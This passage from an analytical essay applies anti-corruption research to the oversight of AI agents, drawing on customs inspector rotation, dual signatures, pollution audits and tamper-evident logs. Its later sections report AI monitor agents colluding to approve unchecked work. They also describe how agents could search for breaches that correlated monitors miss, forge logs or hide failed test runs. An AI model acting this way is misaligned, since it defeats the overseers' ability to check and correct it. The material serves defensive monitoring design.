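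In an experiment published in 2004, Abbink tested rotation with students in Bonn. Half the participants played firms and half played officials for 30 rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency, for a fee of two talers. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered, but accepting carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

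The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one gave each player 36 talers. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

If the firm paid six talers and the official returned the favour, each finished the round with 48. If the official took the six talers and then decided honestly, the official finished with 54 and the firm with 28. The official therefore gained from returning the favour only if it brought in more bribes later.

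Eighteen pairs had played all 30 rounds together. Another 27 firms and 27 officials got a new partner at random in each round. With changing partners, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds with a harmful decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials turned down bribes about as often as before, but more of them took the money and gave nothing in return.

Two later experiments also found that rotation made officials less useful to bribers, but its effect on the bribes offered was less consistent. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not change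 the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

Abbink's participants changed partners every round and could not find out how an official had behaved before, whereas a skipper in a harbour can ask his friends about the new inspector. The experiment also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the training and time officials need to learn a new job.

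### Choosing the inspector in Madagascar

Officially, customs at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, already assigned work at random. Each of the roughly 16 inspectors there oversaw about $17 million in taxes a year and dealt with brokers, who file import declarations for importers. Inspectors earned about 21 times the country's income per head and kept 5 to 20% of the fines they issued. But only 6% of inspectors in a national survey said that customs punished unethical conduct.

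The customs software should give each new declaration to whichever inspector on duty has the shortest queue. A fast inspector gets more work, but should handle about the same share of every broker's declarations. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) looks for manipulation by checking whether these shares differ. An inspector who clears 8% of all declarations in a half-year should clear about 14 of the 173 that an average broker files. If the inspector clears 50 of them, somebody has probably interfered with the assignment.

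To allow for chance, Chalendard and colleagues simulated random assignment thousands of times, using a range of estimates of how fast each inspector worked. They flagged a pair if, under nearly every estimate, it met more often than in 99% of the simulated assignments. Flagged pairs handled 10.3% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017. The share was far lower where nobody had a reason to pick an inspector, at 0% for tax-exempt imports and 1% for those of trusted traders, whose goods inspectors do not check.

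The flagged declarations tended to carry higher taxes and list lower prices than other declarations for similar goods. Inspectors were still more lenient with them. For every ten percentage points by which an inspector's share of a broker's declarations exceeded the expected share, clearance was about 20% faster. The chance that the inspector recorded fraud was also 2.8 percentage points lower, against an average of 8%.

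Chalendard and colleagues estimate that a flagged declaration would have brought in 26% more tax if inspectors had treated it like the rest, or $2,962 on top of an average of $11,423. The port's total tax revenue would have been about 3% higher. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss. The scheme sent them the most valuable shipments, so they collected more tax per declaration than their honest colleagues and could look like top performers.

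Corruption is an inference, because the data do not record bribes, but the other explanations fit poorly. The results held up when Chalendard and colleagues allowed for inspectors' workload, their experience with particular goods and their familiarity with a broker. An outside auditor noticed that somebody was using the computer system's administrator account, which can override basic settings, several times a day, when staff normally need it a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who does not usually meet clients.

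The port manager could reassign declarations by hand, for instance when an inspector was ill. Those reassignments made the pairings more lopsided.

Newly arrived inspectors handled fewer flagged declarations than established inspectors. This fits the case for rotation, though the IT staff may also have preferred to send work to people they already trusted.

Brokers and inspectors would still know each other under honest random assignment. A broker with 173 declarations in half a year would meet each of the 16 inspectors about 11 times. Random assignment stops a broker from choosing the inspector, but the two can still make a deal after they are paired. Chalendard and colleagues' method would miss such deals, so their estimate covers only part of the corruption at the port.

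### How the manipulation came back

On 18 November 2017, customs handed the job of assigning inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that already assessed the risk of each shipment. Suspicious pairings fell almost to zero. Customs had also punished several inspectors and suspended the head of IT, which may explain some of the fall.

About four months later, the pairings returned. Customs IT staff had found a way to briefly switch off the messages that notified GasyNet of new declarations. GasyNet could not assign declarations it did not know about, so the staff could again steer them to chosen inspectors. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, about 7%. Some of these came from brokers who had no part in the scheme and happened to file while the messages were off.

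The withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who had been paired with the same brokers too often before the reform. The declarations that GasyNet assigned showed hardly any sign of favoured pairs.

A withheld declaration that reached a favoured inspector would have brought in $11,223 more, an increase of 130%, if the inspector had treated it normally. The port lost about 2.6% of its tax revenue in this period, slightly less than the 3% it had lost before. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the scheme recovered most of its value while using fewer declarations.

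GasyNet spotted the gap by comparing its list each day with the list of declarations that had cleared customs. Better computer systems eventually ended the manipulation.

### Letting the best performers choose their posts

Governments can also use transfers to reward good work. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019), in *Making Moves Matter*, tested this in a two-year trial with 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab. The best performers had first choice of posts. The scheme raised the annual growth of tax revenue by 30 to 41%, so growth of 10% would have become 13 to 14%.

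The International Growth Centre (IGC), which helped fund the trial, reports in *Tournaments for postings* that the effect disappeared in the second year for inspectors who went through the contest twice in a row. Frequent moves are also disruptive. Inspectors are the government's main source of local tax information, according to J-PAL's *Incentivizing Property Tax Inspectors through Performance-Based Postings in Pakistan*, and a newcomer has to learn the area. IGC (2018) warned that the disruption could outweigh the gains from better performance.

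Rewarding inspectors for performance does not by itself break up corrupt relationships. An inspector who wins first choice could pick a post because it offers good bribes, and higher revenue does not show how many inspectors take bribes. In Toamasina, a ranking by tax collected could have given first choice to some of the most corrupt inspectors. Such a contest needs a measure of performance that corrupt inspectors cannot improve by choosing their own cases.

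### Forest guards and local knowledge

A forest guard's work depends even more on knowing the area. The rules of the Indian state of Odisha require a guard to learn about everything that happens in his patrol area, and "no excuse of ignorance will be accepted". *Ethnography of the Forest Guard* describes how guards also interpret forest policy and explain it to villagers. A guard who moves every few years has to learn a new area each time, while the poachers stay where they are.

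In October 2020, the forest department in the Indian state of Assam ordered the transfer of frontline staff who had spent three years in one place. *Conservationists flag forest dept move to transfer frontline staff* (Thakur, 2020) reports warnings from conservationists that this could weaken protection in parks that were already short of staff. OrissaPOST reported that senior forest officers in India have also objected to transfers, citing a 2013 Supreme Court order that gives them a minimum term in each post. A minimum term can protect an honest officer from a superior who uses transfers as punishment.

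These are rules and complaints, and none measures poaching or bribery before and after a transfer. Judging by the harbours Sundström studied, the result would depend on where an officer goes. A transfer would take an inspector away from schoolfriends and cousins who poach. But if bribery is as widespread as the inspectors said, the new manager and colleagues might well be corrupt too.

### Replacing a colluding AI agent

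An operator can easily replace an AI monitor by starting a new copy. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether replacing monitors breaks up collusion in a variant of the ten-round reviewing game. The agents looked for bugs in short programs and could send each other only two 200-character messages per round. As before, the complete log never fit within the limit, so the rule always required rejection, but the points usually favoured approval.

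Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had approved each other's work without the log in two rounds, then saved their complete history, collecting 15 histories for each of three models. Cahyono then restarted the game from each history several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows how often both agents approved without the log in the rounds that followed.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
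|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Points stop, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Points stop, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for unchecked approval, not explained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, points stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, points continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, points continue | 12% | 79% | 16% |

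Pairs that never received any points never colluded, so the points were needed to start collusion. Once collusion had started, it mostly continued without the points. GPT-6-Luna's drop to 56% was not consistent across the 15 histories and could be due to chance.

When one agent was replaced after the points had stopped, the agent that stayed still approved unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The replacement seems to solve the problem only because the newcomer rejected everything. In a further test, GPT-6-Luna was told that its partner was new, and its rate of approving unchecked work stayed at 73%.

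When the points continued, the newcomer learned to approve as well. Within five rounds, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent had colluded at least twice in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for pairs of new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs started colluding again in every run, with or without an experienced agent.

The newcomers in these tests had no memory of earlier rounds, whereas an inspector who moves to a new harbour remembers the old one. If an operator moved experienced agents between pairs, two that had both learned to approve could collude at their first meeting. If each approved a stranger's work as often as the agents that stayed behind did, independently of the other, both would approve in about 53% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 98% with DeepSeek and 31% with Gemini. Cahyono did not test this, so these numbers are rough estimates.

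### Memory and a rule nobody could follow

Wiping both agents' memory when the points stopped ended collusion in all three models. Wiping only part of it was less reliable. Deleting past messages stopped collusion between GPT-6-Luna pairs, but Gemini pairs still colluded in 45% of rounds and DeepSeek pairs in every round. Deleting the private notes, where an agent may first relax the rule, left pairs of every model colluding in at least 66% of rounds. Once collusion has started, the rest of the record seems to be enough to sustain it.

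In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents could remember only the last five rounds, and their collusion faded as they forgot the rounds with points. An operator could wipe their memory after every round, but they would then also lack useful experience, like a forest guard who is always new to the area.

The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, then gave one agent faulty work for three rounds. Partners that had been colluding approved it in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. The change worked without penalizing or replacing any agent. Because all of the planted work was faulty, the test shows that the agents used the evidence once they had it. It doesn't show what they would do if a log later failed to arrive.

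The agents did not seem to be protecting each other. In another test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost ten points if the agent truthfully answered "no". None of the 60 answers was a lie, although colluding agents had approved 50 of the 60 pieces of work. They apparently believed a summary was good enough. Replacing a partner does little to change that belief, since it does not depend on who the partner is.

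These results all come from one game, and only from pairs that began colluding within ten rounds. In a small test with database searches instead of code, GPT-6-Luna colluded in only 1 of 25 rounds after being told that the points had stopped. How long collusion lasts therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

### Copies, new versions and different models

When a human inspector leaves, he takes with him his friendships and his sense of which skippers pay. A new copy of a model has the same weights as the old one, so if the model became lenient during training, every copy is lenient. If it became lenient through experience, a copy that inherits its memory will be lenient too, and a copy with a blank memory can learn to be lenient from the same feedback.

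When monitors are copies of the same model, the monitored party can also use what it learned about one on the next. A skipper has to find out what each new inspector will accept, but an agent that has persuaded one copy can try the same argument on the others.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) survey how measures against human collusion might apply to AI. Their version of rotation includes changing the model version, the agents' partners or the monitor's set-up. They also point out that developers can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost. If a platform bans Model A, the model's developer could change 1% of the parameters and bring it back as Model A.1 with a clean record. Similarly, a company could say it had rotated its monitor when nothing relevant had changed.

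Idowu and colleagues add that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same behaviour without communicating. They recommend mixing models that differ in design, training and developer. Their paper is a survey, and they did not test these proposals on monitors.

Some evidence on mixing comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which AI sellers set prices over many rounds. Two sellers earn more if both keep prices high, but each has an incentive to undercut the other. The researchers told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" sellers to maximise it over a short one.

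| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| A language model and a simpler learning program | 2 to 8% |

Differences in goals, information and type of program all weakened collusion, but a difference in size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. None of these sellers was checking whether another had followed a rule, so the percentages are weak evidence about monitors. They suggest, though, that a smaller model from the same family may be a poor monitor for a larger one.

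The reviewing game is closer to monitoring, but its results are less encouraging. Cahyono also replaced one agent with a different model while the points continued, and collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Collusion did fall to 57% of rounds, though, when a new GPT-6-Luna agent joined an experienced DeepSeek agent, compared with 79% when the newcomer was another DeepSeek agent. Luo and colleagues tested a training method called PROVE on another team's version of the game. A reviewer trained with it usually still demanded evidence when its partner was untrained, so a newcomer's training may matter more than its developer.

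### Where rotation has held up

Rotation has worked best when nobody could profit from deciding who went where. In Abbink's laboratory, players were paired at random and could not influence the pairing. In Toamasina, random assignment worked while every declaration reached GasyNet. When some declarations stopped going through GasyNet, it worked only for the rest. In Andhra Pradesh, the officials who controlled transfers sold the posts, so moving engineers around gave these officials more posts to sell.

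The people who run the system also need protection. Customs managers in Madagascar faced strikes, personal threats and intimidation from well-connected firms, according to researchers writing in the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*. The researchers credit support from senior officials, including the finance ministry, with helping the managers carry on.

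Rotation also works only if the newcomer behaves differently and has a reason to keep doing so. A transfer to another corrupt substation meets neither condition. New AI agents in the reviewing game did start out following the rule, but many soon learned from the points to break it. An operator who replaces both agents but leaves the points as they are may gain very little time, since every new DeepSeek pair was colluding within four rounds.

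## Second signatures and records the monitor cannot change

Unlike rotation, dual custody leaves the monitor in place but takes away the power to act alone. A fisheries department could require a second inspector to sign every inspection sheet. It could also install a sealed scale on the pier that sends each weight straight to head office, so that no inspector can change the figure. The second inspector adds another person's judgement, but may be open to bribes too. Bribing an inspector cannot change the scale's reading, but the scale records only the weight, and someone still has to decide what to do about it.

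### What a second signature costs a briber

In the earlier example, the skipper faces a fine of 10,000 and the inspector loses 40,000 if head office discovers their deal. With a 15% chance of discovery, the skipper will pay up to 8,500 and the inspector will accept 6,000, so they can agree on a bribe. If two inspectors must sign and each stands to lose 40,000, they will want at least 12,000 between them, which is more than the skipper will pay. The second signature lowers the share of deals that head office must discover to stop bribery from 20% to about 11%.

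A second inspector also makes it less likely that everyone involved will take a bribe. If one official in four takes bribes and two officials decide independently, both will accept about 6% of the time.

These calculations assume that the second inspector has as much to lose as the first and decides independently. In the harbours Sundström studied, inspectors caught taking part in poaching could keep their jobs, so two inspectors together would still have little to lose. The second inspector also might not decide independently, since he could be the first one's cousin or the manager who already takes a share.

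### Officials who can talk it over

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the idea with 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send another, the official, up to 12 units of game money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units to return the favour, which earned the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the aid organisation Doctors Without Borders.

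Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Paired officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Officials deciding alone completed a corrupt deal in 25% of cases. Pairs completed one in 47% of cases when each member received the full bribe, and in 42% when they had to split it. Deciding in pairs increased corruption much more than splitting the bribe reduced it.

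Officials often gave up their veto. When the two officials in a pair at first disagreed about returning the favour, they eventually returned it 73% of the time if each received the full bribe and 53% of the time if they split it. In their messages to each other, officials mentioned the harm to others in about 12% of statements and argued for a strategy that would bring in more money in 56% (some statements did both).

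Pairs were also better at getting larger bribes. Schikora estimates that a bribe of 2 units bought the favour 15% of the time from a single official and 9% of the time from a pair in which each official received the full amount. For a bribe of 8 units, the figures were 56% and 72%. A briber dealing with a pair over ten rounds could learn that small bribes rarely worked and large ones usually did.

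The experiment left out much of what makes a second signature threatening in real life. Officials could not report each other or be dismissed, and the same people stayed together for all ten rounds. The experiment shows that a veto can fail when its holders profit from not using it, but a department that rewarded inspectors for exposing a colleague might get a different result.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two bribers, rather than two officials, to agree before a bribe could be paid. The bribers could not talk to each other. The requirement made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noted that the pairs who became more corrupt in earlier experiments had been able to talk, unlike these bribers.

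Horten tested this at the University of Passau with 177 people, most of them students. A bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it, and in one of the two versions they could chat for 30 seconds first. Without the chat, each official accepted about 50% of bribes and both accepted 25%, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, individual acceptance hardly changed, at 52%, but both accepted 41% of the time and both refused 38% of the time, up from 25% for each.

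Talking therefore helped the officials agree but did not make the average official noticeably more willing to take a bribe. The stakes were low, since participants earned snacks and the harm to society was a torn sheet of paper. But the result explains how a second signature can lose most of its value even if nobody becomes less honest.

### Pairs that lie together

A second person can also encourage dishonesty when no one offers a bribe. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), one player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the reported numbers matched, both players earned that number in euros; otherwise they earned nothing. Honest players would match about 16.7% of the time.

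Pairs reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, compared with 55% for people who played both roles alone. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds. In all five pairs where the first player reported a six every time, the second player reported a match every time. Only five of the second players in the other 15 pairs did so.

Matches fell sharply, to 41.5%, when the second player received one euro per round whatever the dice showed. Fixing the first player's pay instead had a similar effect, although the second player still decided whether the numbers matched. Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison in the United Kingdom and found much the same, including when they doubled the payments.

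Players still lied under fixed pay, since 41.5% is well above the 16.7% expected from honest players. In a separate dice experiment, *Can Honesty Oaths, Peer Interaction, or Monitoring Mitigate Lying?* found that pairs lied at least as much as individuals, even when one member was assigned to monitor the other. Paying a second signatory separately removes one reason to lie, but the signatory may still want to help a partner.

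Talking also makes this worse. Aarhus University's *Communication encourages groups to cheat* describes two similar experiments with 1,187 people in total. In the second, even chatting about everyday matters apparently led some people to lie for a stranger. Silent pairs reported 34% matches, pairs who could chat but not discuss the task reported 43%, and pairs who could discuss anything reported 51.6%.

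| Experiment | Measure | Alone | Pairs that could not talk | Pairs that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schikora | Corrupt deals completed | 25% | – | 42–47% |
| Horten | Bribes both officials accepted | – | 25% | 41% |
| Weisel and Shalvi | Matches reported | 55% | 81.5% | – |
| Aarhus, first experiment | Matches reported | 32.8% | 44.6% | 60.5% |
| Aarhus, second experiment | Matches reported | – | 34% | 51.6% |

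Rows with different measures are not comparable, but within each experiment the pairs that could talk did worst. Silent pairs in the dice games still lied more than individuals, so silence alone did not make two people safer than one. Those players earned money only by agreeing with each other. The case for a second signature is strongest when the signatories cannot confer, do not work together for long, and gain nothing by agreeing.

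Why people are more dishonest together is less clear. In *Easier Together* (2024), people were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs two people to agree, than in embezzlement with the same outcomes. The paper attributes this to deciding jointly. But in *Essays on corruption and responsibility*, sharing responsibility made no significant difference to people's willingness to embezzle. Krasteva (2025), in *What Do You Recommend?*, argues that honest team members adjust to dishonest colleagues more than the reverse. That would fit the officials in Munich who gave up their veto.

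Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments involving 10,923 participants and found less joint lying in field studies than in laboratories, and less when the lies harmed a third party. But they also found that people lied more when their partners did, and that lying increased as a task went on. Two inspectors who share a pier for years have much longer to influence each other than students in an hour-long experiment.

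### Automatic pollution monitors in China

Chinese city officials used to report local air pollution to the central government, and cleaner figures reflected well on them. The government began introducing automatic monitors in 2014. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) describes how these monitors revealed the extent of underreporting.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares pollution readings just before and after automatic monitors took over, which happened on different days in different places. The air should be about as dirty the day after automation as the day before, so a sudden jump in the readings points to a change in reporting. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre wide, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.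 If the new readings were right, the old reports had shown only about 74% of the true pollution.

New equipment can also give higher readings for technical reasons. But Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in cities that had been more polluted, where officials had more to hide. Underreporting was also greater in poorer cities, which could reflect worse equipment as well as dishonesty.

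Residents seem to have believed the new figures. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which predict purchases well, rose after automation. The earlier false reports had therefore made officials look better and also led people to take fewer precautions, because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

Automation stopped the officials from writing down lower numbers, but they could still interfere with the air that reached the sensor. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the intakes of automatic monitors, which then accurately recorded the filtered air. A court later convicted the officials.

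### Satellites over the Amazon and time clocks in Rajasthan

In the Brazilian Amazon, a satellite system called DETER has sent alerts about newly cleared forest to the environmental authorities since 2004. If a guard takes a bribe to ignore a clearing, his superiors may still learn of it from the alerts. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) used clouds, which block the satellite's view, to estimate the effect of the resulting enforcement. Where clouds hid more of the forest, the authorities were less active, and more deforestation followed.

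This makes a good test because nobody, including loggers, controls where clouds form. However, it measures the combined effect of satellites and enforcement. An alert shows where trees have disappeared, but an inspector still has to travel there, identify whoever is responsible and issue a fine. The inspector can still take a bribe, although head office now has a list of places where it should expect a report.

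The people who publish the record also need protection. In 2019, Brazil's government dismissed the head of INPE, the space research institute that runs the system, after he publicly defended data showing a rise in deforestation. The satellites kept recording, but the dismissal gave others reason to fear publishing unwelcome figures.

Time clocks for nurses in the Indian state of Rajasthan failed at a later step. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster worked with a charity and the local health administration to reduce nurses' absences from government health centres (*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, 2008). Nurses had to stamp a register with a time clock on certain days, and the administration agreed to cut the pay of those who were absent too often.

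At first, roughly twice as many nurses were at work as in comparable centres without the scheme. Then the administration accepted more and more "exempt days", on which a nurse had an approved reason to be away. About a year and a half after it started, the scheme no longer had any effect. The nurses did not need to tamper with the clock, because the administrators decided which absences counted.

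In all of these cases a machine took over making the original record, but people still placed the equipment, decided on exceptions and chose whether to punish anyone. In Chicago, people also controlled the red-light camera contracts, where the bribery took place. A principal who automates a record should expect anyone who profited from falsifying it to look for an opportunity in the tasks people still do.

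### When two AI monitors miss the same breaches

An AI developer can add a second signature cheaply by sending each action to two monitors and blocking it if either objects. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of breaches. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first misses, so together they miss 1% of breaches. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 5%. If both miss the same breaches, together they still miss 10%, and the developer pays for a second monitor that catches no additional breaches.

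The second monitor also has to be good at the job. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands and the human testers missed about 86%. If their errors were independent, requiring approval from both would lower the miss rate only from 11% to about 9.5%. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because a user who knows a classifier has approved a command may look at it less carefully.

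False alarms rise when either monitor can block an action. If each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions and their errors are independent, together they block almost 10%. A company that wants fewer interruptions might then make both monitors more lenient, which would reduce the benefit of having two.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will often agree simply because both are right. On questions with four options, they would agree about 81.3% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 90% of the time, the excess is about 46% of the gap between that chance level and complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

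Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Models from different companies can resemble each other too, so this favouritism may not be limited to models of the same family.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

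To calculate how often two monitors will both miss a breach, a developer needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is wrong. The 60% figure doesn't show this, because it measures how often the models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate the developer needs depends on the breaches, so the developer has to test both monitors on the same examples and count the ones that both miss.

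In Zhou's experiment, wrong answers written to persuade one judge got past a unanimous panel of three judges from different families more than half the time. An agent that can try many versions of an action could deliberately do something similar by searching for the few breaches that both monitors miss.

Keeping AI monitors from talking to each other helps less than it does with people. Two officials differ in upbringing and conscience, but two copies of one model have the same weights and may make the same mistake without communicating. Communication can still add to the problem. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired agents with different attitudes to risk and found that their choices moved towards their partners', as people's do. The agents showed little sign of adjusting to each other in return, so a monitor that sees another's verdict might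 just move towards it.

It therefore makes sense to have each monitor give its verdict before it sees the other's, and to choose monitors that rarely miss the same breaches. A cheaper monitor with different weaknesses may be worth more than a second copy of the best one. The monitors' rewards should not depend on agreement, or training could teach them to match each other, much as the dice players did.

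### Signatures and logs that an agent cannot forge

A signed record can settle some questions of fact on which a second model can only give an opinion. Suppose an agent reports that its code has passed a set of tests. The program that ran the tests can attach a digital signature, calculated from the results with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. If the agent changes even one character of the results, the check fails.

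Signed logs address a weakness in Luo and colleagues' evidence-based reward, which a reviewer could earn with a forged log. A common type of signature is 88 characters long as text, so it would fit in one of the reviewing game's 200-character messages. The reviewer would still need to get the log from somewhere else and read it, because a valid signature proves only that the log is genuine and doesn't show whether the work in it is good.

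The test program should sign its result together with the exact version of the code, the task and the time. If the signature covers only the words "all tests passed", an agent can reuse it for a later version that fails.

Even genuine results can mislead if the agent chooses which ones to show. Suppose faulty code passes an unreliable test 10% of the time. An agent that runs the test ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one pass, and can present that pass with a valid signature. The principal needs a record of all ten runs to discover that the agent left out the failures.

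An append-only log can provide a record that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones without leaving a trace. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the text. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the system regularly sends the latest one to an outside party. Any later change to the entries before it would then conflict with the outside copy.

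Web browsers already rely on a system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. Companies that issue security certificates for websites record them in public append-only logs, where website owners can look for improperly issued certificates. The logs do not stop a company from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if someone checks them.

A log cannot show events that were never sent to it. In Madagascar, GasyNet had no record of the declarations that customs staff withheld from it. A developer can prevent such omissions by making every command pass through the logging system before it runs. If the logging system is down, commands do not run, so the agent has nothing to gain by switching it off.

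The secret keys and the logging system must also be somewhere the agent cannot reach. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that signs its test results could sign any results, including false ones. The signed record would then be as easy to fake as an unsigned one but would look more trustworthy.

Someone still has to decide which entries matter. A busy team could mark a monitor's alerts as "expected behaviour" as freely as the health administrators in Rajasthan granted exempt days. The log would stay intact, but the monitoring would no longer have any effect. The team can record each exception in the same log, with a reason and the approver's name, and require a second signature from someone outside the team who gains nothing when the work goes faster.

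## Auditing the auditors and changing who pays them

An outsider who approves a team's exceptions may gain nothing when the team works faster, but somebody has to choose and pay that outsider. In financial accounting, food safety and timber certification, the company under inspection often does both. An auditor who finds many faults can then lose the client to a more forgiving competitor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

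The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an audit of this kind every year since 1996. An audit firm visits the plant three times a year, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allow the board to strike off a firm that files false reports.

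Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were failing. Taking all the required readings at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Yet plants paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Auditors who charged these prices had probably not taken all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

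Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. As a back-check, engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where one would happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

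Late in the second year, the engineers made similar visits to some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An invented reading in that range makes a plant appear to comply with the law without looking suspiciously low.

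Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Around 30% of plants submitted no report in a typical year, which could distort the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between the plants that reported and those that did not, the fall in false reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

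Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the board saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for serious violations.

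### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show what back-checks or a different payer would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking the readings. And without back-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money, take a side payment from the plant and invent the readings as before.

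The raise alone is unlikely to explain the result. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs per plant, while the average payment rose by 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks would have earned more by continuing to make up the figures.

The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which makes its effect a little easier to separate from theirs. Duflo and colleagues find evidence that it improved the reports further. But they did not assign the bonus at random within the new system, so other differences between the two years could have contributed.

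The limit of three years per plant and the threat of being struck off applied under both systems, so those two safeguards were not enough. In terms of the bribe condition, the back-checks raised the chance of discovery. A permanent scheme would also have to protect the assignment of auditors, which researchers handled in Gujarat but customs staff manipulated in Madagascar.

### Government audits in Indonesia and Brazil

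Governments face a similar problem when they send auditors to check their own officials. If the auditors take a share, as they did in Indonesia's irrigation agency, more audits might just move money from one official to another.

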